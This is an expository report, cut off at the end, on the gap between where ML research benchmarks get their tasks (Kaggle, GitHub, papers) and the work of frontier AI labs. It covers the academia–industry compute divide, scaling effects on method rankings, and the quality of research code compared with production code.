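# Where machine learning research benchmarks get their tasks, and what those sources leave out of industrial lab work

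## What benchmarks sample and what frontier AI work consists of

A machine learning research benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well AI systems can do the work of building other AI systems. The systems tested are usually agents, meaning language models that run code and use tools over many steps. An agent might have to train an image classifier or rerun the experiments in a published paper. The score is typically the share of tasks the agent completes.

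Benchmark builders take many of their tasks from public sources: Kaggle, which hosts data science competitions; GitHub, where programmers store and share code; and published research papers. Other builders hire experts to write new tasks that can be done in a few hours on a few graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most machine learning runs. Forecasters and policymakers read the scores as evidence about frontier AI work, the research and engineering that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do to build their most capable general-purpose models. They care about this work because AI systems that could do all of it might speed up AI progress a great deal. Most of it is unpublished, so benchmark builders outside the companies cannot draw tasks from it directly.

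### The parts of a benchmark task

*Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark task by its prompt, inputs, tools, environment and expected submission. For research agents, it helps to divide a task into four parts. The instructions state what the agent has to produce. The environment is the computer the agent works on, including the files, software, data and GPUs the benchmark builder provides. The budget limits the agent's time, computation or number of attempts. The grader turns the submission into a score. Many benchmarks use an automatic grader, which is a program such as a test suite. In others, a person or a model grades the submission against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

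The newsletter Understanding AI describes a task from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. The task was to speed up a Python tool for backtesting trades by writing custom CUDA kernels, while keeping all of the tool's functions. (A backtester replays past market data to check a trading strategy, and CUDA kernels are small programs that run on a GPU.) The environment for such a task needs the slow tool and a suitable GPU, and the grader has to check that the new version is faster and still does everything the old one did. Programmers hired by METR took about eight hours to do the job. This time measures how hard the task is for people, and the agent's time limit can be different.

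In a workplace, somebody would first have had to notice that the backtester was slow, decide that speeding it up was worth a day of a programmer's time, and choose CUDA kernels as the remedy. The benchmark's instructions supply all of this. Hua and colleagues make the more general point that if the benchmark builder has already picked the relevant documents, a high score is weaker evidence that the agent could have found them, and if the instructions fix the form of the output, it is weaker evidence that the agent could have worked out what form was needed. They regard such simplifications as often reasonable, provided that readers take them into account when interpreting the score.

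### From a score to a claim about other work

If an agent completes 64 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, its success rate on those tasks is 64%. Applying that figure to any other work is an inference from a sample to a population, as when a pollster estimates an electorate's views from a thousand respondents.

A benchmark's source population is the pool of existing work from which its builder takes tasks, such as all completed Kaggle competitions. The target population is the work readers want to learn about from the score, here frontier AI work. Selection filters are the rules a builder uses to exclude parts of the source population. They may drop competitions with very large datasets, for example, or code changes that came without tests.

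If the builder drew the 100 tasks at random, the standard error of the 64% is just under 5 percentage points. With 10,000 tasks, it would fall to about half a point. This error only measures uncertainty about the agent's performance on the population the tasks were drawn from, after filtering. A very large sample of Kaggle competitions would show precisely how well the agent does on Kaggle competitions, but inferring its performance on frontier AI work from that result would be as uncertain as before.

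Hua and colleagues use SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark made from real GitHub issues (bug reports and requests for changes), to show how narrow a claim a benchmark score justifies. A higher score supports the claim that an agent can write a patch that passes a particular set of tests, given an issue and a snapshot of the code repository. The wider claim that the agent is good at software engineering needs a further argument that the benchmark represents other parts of the job, such as clarifying requirements, reviewing code and planning deployment. The score is not evidence that agents do either well or badly at code review.

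A coverage gap is a kind of work that occurs in the target population but that no task in the benchmark represents. Contamination is a different problem, in which a task or its solution appears in a model's training data. An agent that has seen the solution may be recalling it, and its score is then a misleading measure of its ability even on the source population. Benchmarks that draw on public sources are at risk of contamination because model developers train on much of the same public material.

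### A task list for frontier AI work

Finding coverage gaps requires a list of what the target population contains. Economists who study automation have such a list for the whole economy in O\*NET, a US occupational database that describes about 1,000 jobs and the tasks and skills each requires. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 major studies of AI's effect on work and found that most of this research relies heavily on O\*NET data.

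*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a June 2026 post by three researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, argues that the O\*NET database is too coarse for frontier AI work. The closest occupation they found was "Computer and Information Research Scientists", for which O\*NET lists 15 tasks. One is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", and nearly everything an AI engineer does would fit that description. This coarseness is understandable, since O\*NET was designed to cover the whole US economy before large language models arrived.

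Grouping the entries better would not help. Hua and colleagues condensed 12,464 O\*NET task statements into 18 activities that recur across occupations, such as analysis, coordination and troubleshooting. These activities work well for comparing a legal benchmark with a medical one. But "troubleshooting" covers both repairing a short training script and recovering a large computing cluster, and the difference between them is what matters here.

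The Epoch AI researchers wrote their own list of more than sixty tasks at frontier AI companies and sorted them into six phases of the research cycle. The list had a partial precursor in *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), for which Owen, working for Epoch AI, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. The short descriptions of the phases below follow OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which used the taxonomy to classify the work of the company's agents. The right-hand column gives related work from Owen's interviews. The pairing, by subject, is this report's own.

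| Phase | What it covers | Related work in Owen's interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Research direction, prioritization |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Experiment plans, ideas for system improvements |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing code, creating a dataset |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Allocating compute, checking logs, investigating network and hardware problems |
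| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Interpreting whether results confirm a hypothesis, studying other work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Communication |

Each phase has inputs and outputs. In the Run phase, for instance, the input might be a benchmark and the software needed to run it, and the output a set of final results. Epoch AI divides this phase into three parts. Monitoring runs means watching training and evaluation runs and fixing problems as they emerge. Hardware infrastructure operations means keeping large clusters healthy, busy and quick to recover. Inference reliability engineering is similar work on the systems that serve finished models to users. Each part is further divided into individual tasks.

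The list also includes writing code for experiments, deciding which experiment to run next, deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe (a procedure for training a model further after its initial training), and writing a memo summarizing the key takeaways. The researchers split a task wherever they thought AI might automate its parts at very different times. They split tasks especially finely where the work requires "taste", as the scaling decision does, because people disagree about how soon AI systems will have it. They considered sorting tasks by stage of model development (pre-training, post-training and inference) but decided against it because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, would belong to several stages and others to none.

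Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0 AI adds nothing, at 3 it does large chunks under close human direction, and at 5 it works end to end with little or no human involvement. The researchers call these ratings quite subjective. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic has since used the same scale to build an automation index from internal work records, including Slack messages.

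The researchers based the list on a literature review and brainstorming, not on observation of work inside a company, and they present it as a first attempt that may describe some tasks wrongly and miss others. Epoch AI published it in a newsletter that carries its authors' views, not necessarily the organisation's. The list's resemblance to Owen's interviews offers some reassurance but not independent confirmation, because the researchers say earlier work inspired their categories and thank Owen for his feedback. Owen also interviewed only eight people. The list describes how people do AI research now, and the researchers acknowledge that AI systems may eventually make progress in quite different ways. For example, a system that could pass on its findings by other means might not need the takeaways memo.

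Even so, a rough list shows a probable gap in coverage. Owen collected suggestions for new evaluations from his eight interviewees, area by area. He recorded no concrete suggestion for organizing distributed training (training one model across many machines at once), although two of the eight stressed its importance. He noted that benchmarks and research publications document this work less than other areas, and that it is vital at large compute budgets. In Epoch AI's terms, most of it belongs to the Run phase.

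### Splitting the difference between benchmark and lab

Some algebra makes it clearer how a benchmark score can go wrong as an estimate of success on frontier AI work. Divide all the work into kinds, and number the kinds k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let b be the share of the benchmark's tasks that belong to a given kind, and w the share of the lab's work that does. Let p be the agent's success rate on benchmark tasks of that kind, and q its success rate on lab work of the same kind. The benchmark score B and the success rate on lab work W are then weighted averages:

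B = Σ b p  and  W = Σ w q,

where Σ means a sum over all kinds of work. Subtract W from B, add and subtract Σ w p, and collect terms:

B − W = Σ (b − w) p + Σ w (p − q).

The sum on the left is the part of the gap that comes from the benchmark's mix of tasks differing from the lab's. It is positive when the benchmark has too many of the kinds of task the agent does well. The sum on the right is the part that comes from benchmark tasks being easier than lab work of the same kind, perhaps because their instructions are cleaner, because a selection filter removed the awkward cases, or because of contamination. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in two countries when one has an older population.

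The numbers in the following example are invented, and so are the labels.

| Kind of work | b | w | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Debugging | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Operating large training runs | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The benchmark score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. Success on lab work is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.29. The gap is 0.35. The different mix of work accounts for 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.21 of it, and the benchmark's easier tasks account for the other 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.14.

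The p of 0.1 in the bottom row is an assumption, because the benchmark contains no tasks about large training runs from which to measure it. The assumed value doesn't affect the total gap of 0.35, but it does affect how much of the gap is attributed to the mix and how much to the easier tasks. With an assumed value of 0.5, the mix would account for 0.09 and the easier tasks for 0.26.

This also limits what a reader can do with a published score. A reader who knew the lab's shares w could reweight the benchmark results to match them, as pollsters do when they have reached too few young voters. The two kinds of work that the benchmark covers would contribute 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.40. The remaining 30% of the work could add anything from 0 to 0.30, so the reweighted score lies between 0.40 and 0.70. Leaving out the missing kind and rescaling the other two gives 0.57, but this assumes that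 the agent does as well on large training runs as on the rest. Reweighting can correct for having too few tasks of some kind, but if the benchmark has none, new tasks or another sort of evidence are needed.

In practice outsiders do not know w either. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the empirical information on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The weights also depend on what w measures. Owen found that high-level planning takes researchers relatively little time but is crucial to a project's productivity, so it would get a small weight if w measured working hours and a large one if w measured importance. Finally, a weighted average lets success at one kind of work make up for failure at another. OpenAI describes its own research as a process in which a failure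 at any step can hold up the whole loop. If that is right, W overstates what an agent could accomplish there on its own.

### Scale, code maturity, secrecy and success criteria

The usual sources of benchmark tasks differ from frontier AI work in four main ways. Epoch AI illustrates several of them by contrasting fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model (a 2019 language model) with coordinating five projects at once in a million-line codebase, without a clear criterion for success.

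Scale affects both parts of the gap. Debugging on one GPU and debugging across a large cluster may share a name but differ greatly in difficulty, which makes p larger than q. Other work, such as keeping the cluster running, hardly exists at small scale, which leaves a coverage gap in the benchmark.

Mature code mostly makes the same kind of work harder. Companies train their deployed models with production training code, a codebase that many people share and maintain over a long time. In that codebase, a change that would take ten minutes in a new research script may break something a colleague depends on.

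Because AI companies keep much of their work secret, their tasks are missing from the public sources that benchmarks sample, and there is no public record of how much of the work each kind of task makes up. Secrecy may also make a lab's own work harder for an agent, which cannot have learned an unpublished system from public training data. Owen reports this concern about distributed training, but his interviewees were unsure whether it is a major obstacle.

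What p and q mean depends on the success criteria. A benchmark builder who wants an automatic grader needs tasks whose results a program can check. Deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe doesn't qualify, because the company finds out whether it chose well only after paying for the larger run, and may never find out if it decides against the recipe.

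## The gap in computing power between universities and industry since 2012

Most published research on large AI models comes from universities, so most of the experiments that benchmark builders find in papers are ones university researchers could afford to run. Researchers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. They call computing power "compute" for short.

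### From university labs to companies

The usual starting date for the gap is 2012, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took off unexpectedly. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and top-50 universities participated increasingly in the major AI conferences after that year. They attributed the divergence between large firms and less prestigious universities to access to computing power, and called it the "compute divide".

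*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) starts from a dataset of about 650 notable models and counts a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its period. University labs built about 65% of the large-scale models of the early 2010s and about 10% of those of the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams accounted for around 81%. A list of notable models can favour companies, which can more easily reach many users, so the paper excludes models that qualified only through wide use or deployment. It keeps those that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or were very highly cited.

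By 2022, universities had almost stopped training large language models and similar systems. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) released that year, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one. The largest model of this type from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which models protein sequences. Even with access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the team used less than 1% of the compute used to train industry's largest model.

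Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson described the same shift in *Science* in 2023. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces their article, which covers large datasets and skilled researchers as well as computing power. They used a model's parameter count as a proxy for its compute. Industry's share of the ten largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, and in image classification the average industry model of 2021 was 29 times bigger than the average academic one. The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. This article and Besiroglu and colleagues both took their large models from data compiled by Sevilla and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they had used separate data.

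More recent counts show no recovery in academia's share. For 2024, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) puts industry's share of notable models at nearly 90% and reports that Epoch AI identified none from academia. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models: 87 from industry, five from collaborations between companies and universities, two from other organisations and one from academia. These figures cover notable models of all sizes, so they don't continue the series for the top quarter by compute.

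Companies also own most of the computing power in AI supercomputers. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), their share rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. University researchers can rent time on company machines through cloud services if they have the money.

### Academic hardware

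*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 and found that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some with better access could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Of the respondents, 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines, which rules out most practice at distributed training. These percentages are rough because the survey had only 50 respondents and spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels.

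Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long training would take on such hardware by timing a few training steps of well-known models on various GPUs and extrapolating to the full run. One was Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, which its developers had trained on 64 GPUs in three days. On four A100s, data-centre GPUs that cost about $19,000 each at the time, the same training would take 41 days with default software settings and 18 days with the best combination of settings they found. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days. They consider these times better than academics usually expect, and for a single small model they are. But a study of training methods has to compare many runs, and ten runs of 18 days each would occupy the four GPUs for half a year.

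Published papers suggest a similar scale. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses hardware details from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on natural language processing. In 2025, only 11.7% of the papers that stated a GPU count used nine or more. The median paper's hardware could do 1,248 trillion operations per second, roughly the speed of four A100s.

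That median was 91 trillion in 2020, so it rose about fourteenfold in five years. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the compute used to train machine learning models had doubled every six months on average since the early 2010s, a rate that gives about thousandfold growth in five years. The comparison is loose because total compute also depends on how long the GPUs run, but longer runs at universities could not make up so large a difference.

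Both sets of papers include work from companies, and both have large gaps in their data. Only 38.5% of the papers in Chen and colleagues' set named a GPU model and gave a count. Hao and colleagues also surveyed authors, and had GPU counts from both the first author and the paper in 140 cases. In 46% of these, the first author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated. Some respondents explained that they had left experiments out of the final paper. A newer survey of academic hardware would help, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* still relies on the one from April 2024.

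Use of public machines is also uneven across universities. The same 2026 paper reports that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the US, used roughly three-quarters of the time on national computing resources between 2014 and 2023.

### What papers study

Working on existing models is a natural choice for researchers with four GPUs. Most of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents (70–80%) used their GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, running finished models, and training small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. Only 17% reported pre-training, the initial stage of training, which takes the most computing power, and their models had fewer than a billion parameters.

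Hao and colleagues come closest to measuring how much of the literature as a whole addresses each stage of model development. They had a language model, GPT-4o mini, classify the foundation-model papers. It put 48.7% under inference (the use of finished models), 36.1% under post-training and 13.3% under pre-training. Of these three groups, only pre-training papers reported significantly more GPUs. Only 1.5% of the papers were about toolkits or infrastructure. The classification has no separate category for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, so it doesn't show how many papers study reinforcement learning at large scale.

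Companies have made work on existing models easier by releasing weights, the trained values of a model's parameters. Google released the language model BERT in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers on BERT or its close relatives at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. In Hao and colleagues' later sample, Meta's open-weight Llama models were used most often. A researcher who downloads such a model can learn a great deal about how it behaves, but the company has already chosen its architecture, cleaned its training data and dealt with whatever went wrong during training.

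Academia and industry also divide the work by topic. Besiroglu and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million publications in 25 subfields from 2012 to 2021. Where compute-related words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" were 10% more common in abstracts, the share of papers by purely academic teams was 1.73% lower. Lack of hardware may not fully explain this correlation. They point out that a small improvement in a well-explored area can be valuable to a company without being new enough to interest an academic. They also found that prominent industry papers on language processing often dealt with splitting a training run across GPUs, saving memory and keeping training stable, which prominent academic papers in the field mostly did not cover. They give no percentages for this comparison, but these subjects belong to the large-scale engineering that seemed likely to fall into a coverage gap.

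Choosing tasks from company papers would do less to fill the gap than a benchmark builder might expect, because many of those papers also describe small experiments. Hao and colleagues found no strong relationship between the number of GPUs a paper used and whether it came from academia or industry, although industry dominated the top of the range when they measured computing speed instead. Besiroglu and colleagues found that NeurIPS papers from 2021 with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful, on average, as academic papers did. These findings are compatible if a few very large projects raise industry's average, and Besiroglu and colleagues say that some industry teams have resources similar to academics'.

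Choosing the most influential papers would not help much either. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84–90% of all reported GPU capability but only 27–32% of citations. Most highly cited papers were outside that fifth, so selecting papers by citations would still yield mostly small-scale work.

### Rankings that change with scale

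Small experiments would be an adequate substitute for large ones if their results held at any size. The usual yardstick for language models is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Some loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, the reducible loss, tends to fall as a power of the training compute C. Suppose that two training methods have these reducible losses:

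A: 10 · C^−0.05  and  B: 27.5 · C^−0.07.

The numbers are invented. B starts out worse but gains more from each increase in compute. The last column of the table shows how long one run would take on four A100s at the theoretical peak speed that Khandelwal and colleagues give, 310 trillion operations per second each, though real runs are slower.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss of A | Loss of B | Time on four A100s |
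|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1.41 | 1.78 | 80 seconds |
| 10^19 | 1.12 | 1.29 | 2 hours |
| 9 × 10^21 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 12 weeks |
| 10^26 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 2,600 years |

A research group that compared the methods at 10^19 FLOP would correctly report that A was better. A company that relied on this result and used A for a run of 10^26 FLOP would waste a lot of money, since B could have reached the same loss with about a fourteenth of the compute. The curves cross where C^0.02 = 2.75, at about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which is already more compute than a group can get if it can only book its GPUs for days at a time.

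*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real improvements behave like this. It defines the compute-equivalent gain of a new method over an old one as the function f for which the new method with compute C/f(C) does as well as the old one with compute C. If f is constant, the improvement is scale-invariant, and the gain measured in a small experiment also holds for a large run. In the invented example, the gain from A to B is about 0.14 at 10^19 FLOP and 14 at 10^26.

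They first ran ablations on a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. An ablation removes or replaces one component to see how much it contributed. Most of the changes, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word position, gave gains of less than a factor of 2. The paper's 2026 revision puts the combined gain at a factor of 7.9 over an LSTM, the older type of network that the Transformer displaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so measuring improvements one at a time can also mislead about their combined effect.

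Gundlach and colleagues then trained each type of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers, and fitted power laws to the results. The exponent was −0.093 for a modern Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, much as B's does. When they replaced four of the modern Transformer's components with older ones, the exponent was −0.089, which they treat as nearly the same as the modern version's.

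They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, algorithmic improvements since 2012 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and amount of training data contributed another 3.7. These two changes, whose effect depends on the amount of compute used, made up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements together might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 20.

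The extrapolated total is very uncertain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, holding the curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the factor of 3,360 ranged from 485 to 35,860. They were trying to explain an estimate of 22,000 from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted statistical models to published results and concluded that changes in exponents had contributed very little. By contrast, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) regards the new evidence for a bias towards large scales as conclusive. That seems too strong for the overall pattern of progress, because it relies on extrapolating one comparison of architectures across roughly five powers of ten. The growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs within the tested range is much firmer.

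*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests a reason for the bias: researchers may have developed methods that work well at large scale because companies were increasing their compute. If so, researchers who expected to stay at four GPUs would have looked for different methods. Academic research would then differ from frontier AI work in its ideas as well as in the size of its experiments.

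Companies can probably still learn from small runs, because they don't have to compare two methods at a single size. In the invented example, B's loss is 26% above A's at 10^17 FLOP and 15% above it at 10^19. A researcher who plotted each method's loss against compute, producing curves known as scaling laws, would see the gap closing and could predict where the curves cross without doing a large run. Gundlach and colleagues used this approach in their own study, and their final experiments took three days on eight older GPUs. Their results also suggest that most individual improvements are scale-invariant, so a small test may be enough for a routine choice of component.

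Researchers can also tune settings on small models and carry them over to larger ones, a practice called hyperparameter transfer. The best learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, depends on the size of the model, and searching for it at full scale would take too much compute. Gundlach and colleagues searched at 11 small sizes, trying eight values at each with 5% of the usual training data. They then fitted a formula for the best learning rate as a function of model size and used it to set the rate in all their scaling runs. Their models were all tiny, so their work illustrates the method but doesn't establish that it works for frontier models.

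Extrapolation has gone wrong before. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues used scaling laws to recommend putting most of a growing compute budget into a bigger model rather than more training data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues recount that later researchers traced the error to the small size of the original models, a failure to count some of their parameters, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. Models trained by the two recipes perform similarly at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested, but their performance diverges at larger scales.

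A company can guard against such errors by checking its predictions at intermediate sizes. If the researcher in the invented example misjudged the difference between the exponents by 25%, the predicted crossing could fall anywhere from 2 × 10^21 to 9 × 10^22 FLOP. A pair of runs at 10^23 FLOP would show which method was ahead at that scale, but each run would take more than two and a half years on four A100s.

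## Academic research code and production training code

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), gave the first well-known account of how little of a production machine learning system is model code. The ten coauthors, all at Google, wrote that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code, which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. They reported no measurements to support these percentages, which are better read as the impression of experienced engineers.

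Technical debt is the extra work that programmers create for later when they take shortcuts to move quickly, and Sculley and colleagues found much of it outside the model code. In a mature system, the configuration can have more lines than the code, and a setting may be valid only for data logged before a certain date. Engineers also try ideas by adding optional branches to the production code. Each branch takes little work to add, but old ones accumulate until nobody can test every combination. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

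Their examples come from live prediction services, such as one that selects products for a web page, and predate large language models. Some of their worries, such as a model influencing its own future input, matter less when a company trains on a fixed dataset. Configuration and leftover experiments probably matter at least as much, because companies run many experiments on the way to a frontier model.

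### What researchers publish

Benchmark builders who want tasks based on research code usually start from the repositories that authors release with their papers. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to find code links in papers from five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences between 2021 and 2025, then tried to download each repository. For ICML 2025, they found a likely link in 2,734 of 3,339 papers. Downloads failed for 787 of them, and only 1,485 papers (44.5% of the total) led to any training or test code. Some repositories contained only a short readme file. The paper reports that code sharing declined at all five conferences in 2025, although by its own counts sharing rose slightly at ICML, from 43.7% to 44.5%.

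For NeurIPS 2025, their counts give 49%. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) found 77% for the same conference, with 33% of papers providing code, data and trained weights and another 44% providing only code and data. They also searched the supplementary files, where some authors leave their code, and their figures cover only the 687 of 1,000 papers that their classifier could fully verify. Both groups used language models to classify papers, so the true share could lie anywhere between the two figures.

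Companies often release less than universities do. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a common compromise in which a company publishes the trained weights and the code for running the model but withholds the training code. The withheld code is the part most like production training code.

Published code also tends to lack files that help other people run it. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, examined 1,008 repositories linked from ICML 2024 papers. About 95% had a readme file, but only 39.2% had either of the two standard files for listing required libraries. Roughly a quarter were packaged for automatic installation, and few had automated tests. About half had no licence. GitHub's terms let other people view and copy an unlicensed project on the site but not use it in other ways, so a careful benchmark builder might have to leave it out. They looked only for standard names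 in each repository's top folder, so they will have missed some tests and library lists kept elsewhere.

A list of dependencies is less useful without version numbers, because the installer then fetches the newest versions, which may not work with the old code. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) covers 380 repositories, of which 37.6% listed their dependencies and 21.6% gave versions.

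A code smell is a pattern in code that hints at poor design, and programmers can search for smells automatically without running the code. *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance* (Mignard, Costiou and Etien, 2026) reviews several such searches. In one, researchers selected 1,380 Kaggle notebooks for quality, and 56% still triggered at least one error. Another compared 59 deep learning systems with 59 traditional ones and found no significant difference in ten common smells, so untidy code isn't unique to machine learning.

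Mignard and colleagues then checked the code quality of 265,363 notebooks from Kaggle competitions. General Python quality had almost no correlation with the competition score, though notebooks that broke rules specific to machine learning scored slightly lower. Grading only a model's score therefore gives little evidence of whether a colleague could maintain the code. Similarly, maintainers reject some patches that pass every test.

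Research groups have reasons to work this way. Wolter and Veeramacheneni, who want more testing, concede that skipping tests saves time when groups are racing to publish. Tests that train a neural network are slow and need a lot of compute, and the correct output is often unclear. They argue that testing is worth the effort for a group that builds on its own code for years, though it may not be for a script that supports one paper.

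### Whether the published code runs

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the code behind 31 papers that introduced safety benchmarks for language models. Two doctoral researchers independently followed each repository's instructions on a server with four A100 GPUs, with a four-hour limit for setup and debugging. Only 39% of the repositories ran without modification, and 16% had flawless installation guides. These percentages seem to count all 31 papers, four of which had no public repository. If so, 12 of the 27 public repositories (44%) ran without modification.

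Ordinary research code may be worse than benchmark code. Chu and colleagues compared these benchmark repositories with others on the same safety topics and found that the benchmark code scored somewhat better on an automatic quality check and received more frequent updates. Software engineering researchers also publish code that does not run. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that of 100 research artifacts tested from ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, 40 ran, 24 ran in part and 36 did not run. *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that more than half of the artifacts from nearly 300 machine learning papers at security conferences could not be run at all.

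Code can stop working if nobody updates it. Chu and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's Python library, whose version 1.0 broke programs written for earlier versions. Zhang (2019), in *An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers*, looked at more than 1,700 repositories and found that many had become inactive. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) also reports that many research repositories had not been updated since publication, often despite requests from users.

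Abandonment is hard to measure reliably. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) treats a lack of recent commits (saved changes) as a sign of inactivity, but cautions that a project without them may be finished or continue elsewhere. Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, reached a more hopeful conclusion after curating a catalogue of maintained scientific software. This may not hold for code that researchers release once, alongside a paper, and never intend to develop.

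### What production training code adds

Outsiders can't run the same checks on production training code. The closest visible substitutes are open frameworks for large-scale training, such as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, Microsoft's DeepSpeed and the PyTorch developers' TorchTitan. Many programmers work on these frameworks at once. Maintainers review proposed changes before accepting them, and automated tests check that the changes haven't broken existing features.

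The frameworks divide training among many GPUs. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes different data, and the groups then combine their updates. Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer, so the GPUs have to exchange partial results several times per training step. A large run may combine all three, and a programmer who edits one layer has to know which piece of it each GPU holds.

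A large run also has to recover from hardware failures. If a fault stops the run once per 50,000 hours of GPU time on average, a research group with four GPUs would lose a run about once in 17 months and could just start again. A company with 10,000 GPUs would be interrupted every five hours. Its code therefore saves checkpoints, which contain the model's parameters and everything else needed to resume training. The company also needs tools to find the faulty machine and restart the others. This fault rate is an assumption, but published logs of large runs record frequent interruptions of this kind.

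Checkpoints also give engineers a reason to keep training code backward compatible. They may want to resume training from a model saved months ago, or compare a new method with an old run without repeating that run. They can do so only if later versions of the code can still load the old files and reproduce the old settings. A research repository that supports a single paper may have no old runs to stay compatible with.

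Open frameworks can show how a distributed codebase handles parallelism, checkpoints and review. They show much less about the internal software around that codebase at a particular company, such as its job scheduler, data storage and monitoring tools. Their maintainers also write for many outside users, whereas a company can design for its own hardware and habits. Because the frameworks are public, an agent's success in Megatron-LM may overstate how well it would do in a private codebase of the same size and quality.

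### One change in two codebases

Attention lets a language model use earlier words when processing the current one. It consists of parallel units called heads, each of which compares a query from the current word with keys from earlier words. The matches determine how much of each earlier word's value the head takes in. In grouped-query attention, a variant from 2023, several query heads share one key head and one value head. A model with 32 heads of each kind might keep its 32 query heads but have only 8 each for keys and values. A company serving the model stores the keys and values of earlier words, and this change cuts the memory they need to a quarter.

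In a single-file script, a researcher shrinks the two matrices that produce the keys and values, adds a line that repeats each key and value head four times, and retrains the model. The researcher then writes up the result if the loss is acceptable, or undoes the changes if it isn't.

In a shared distributed codebase, the same idea takes more steps. The steps listed below are inferred from how open frameworks work, and a company may combine or reorder them.

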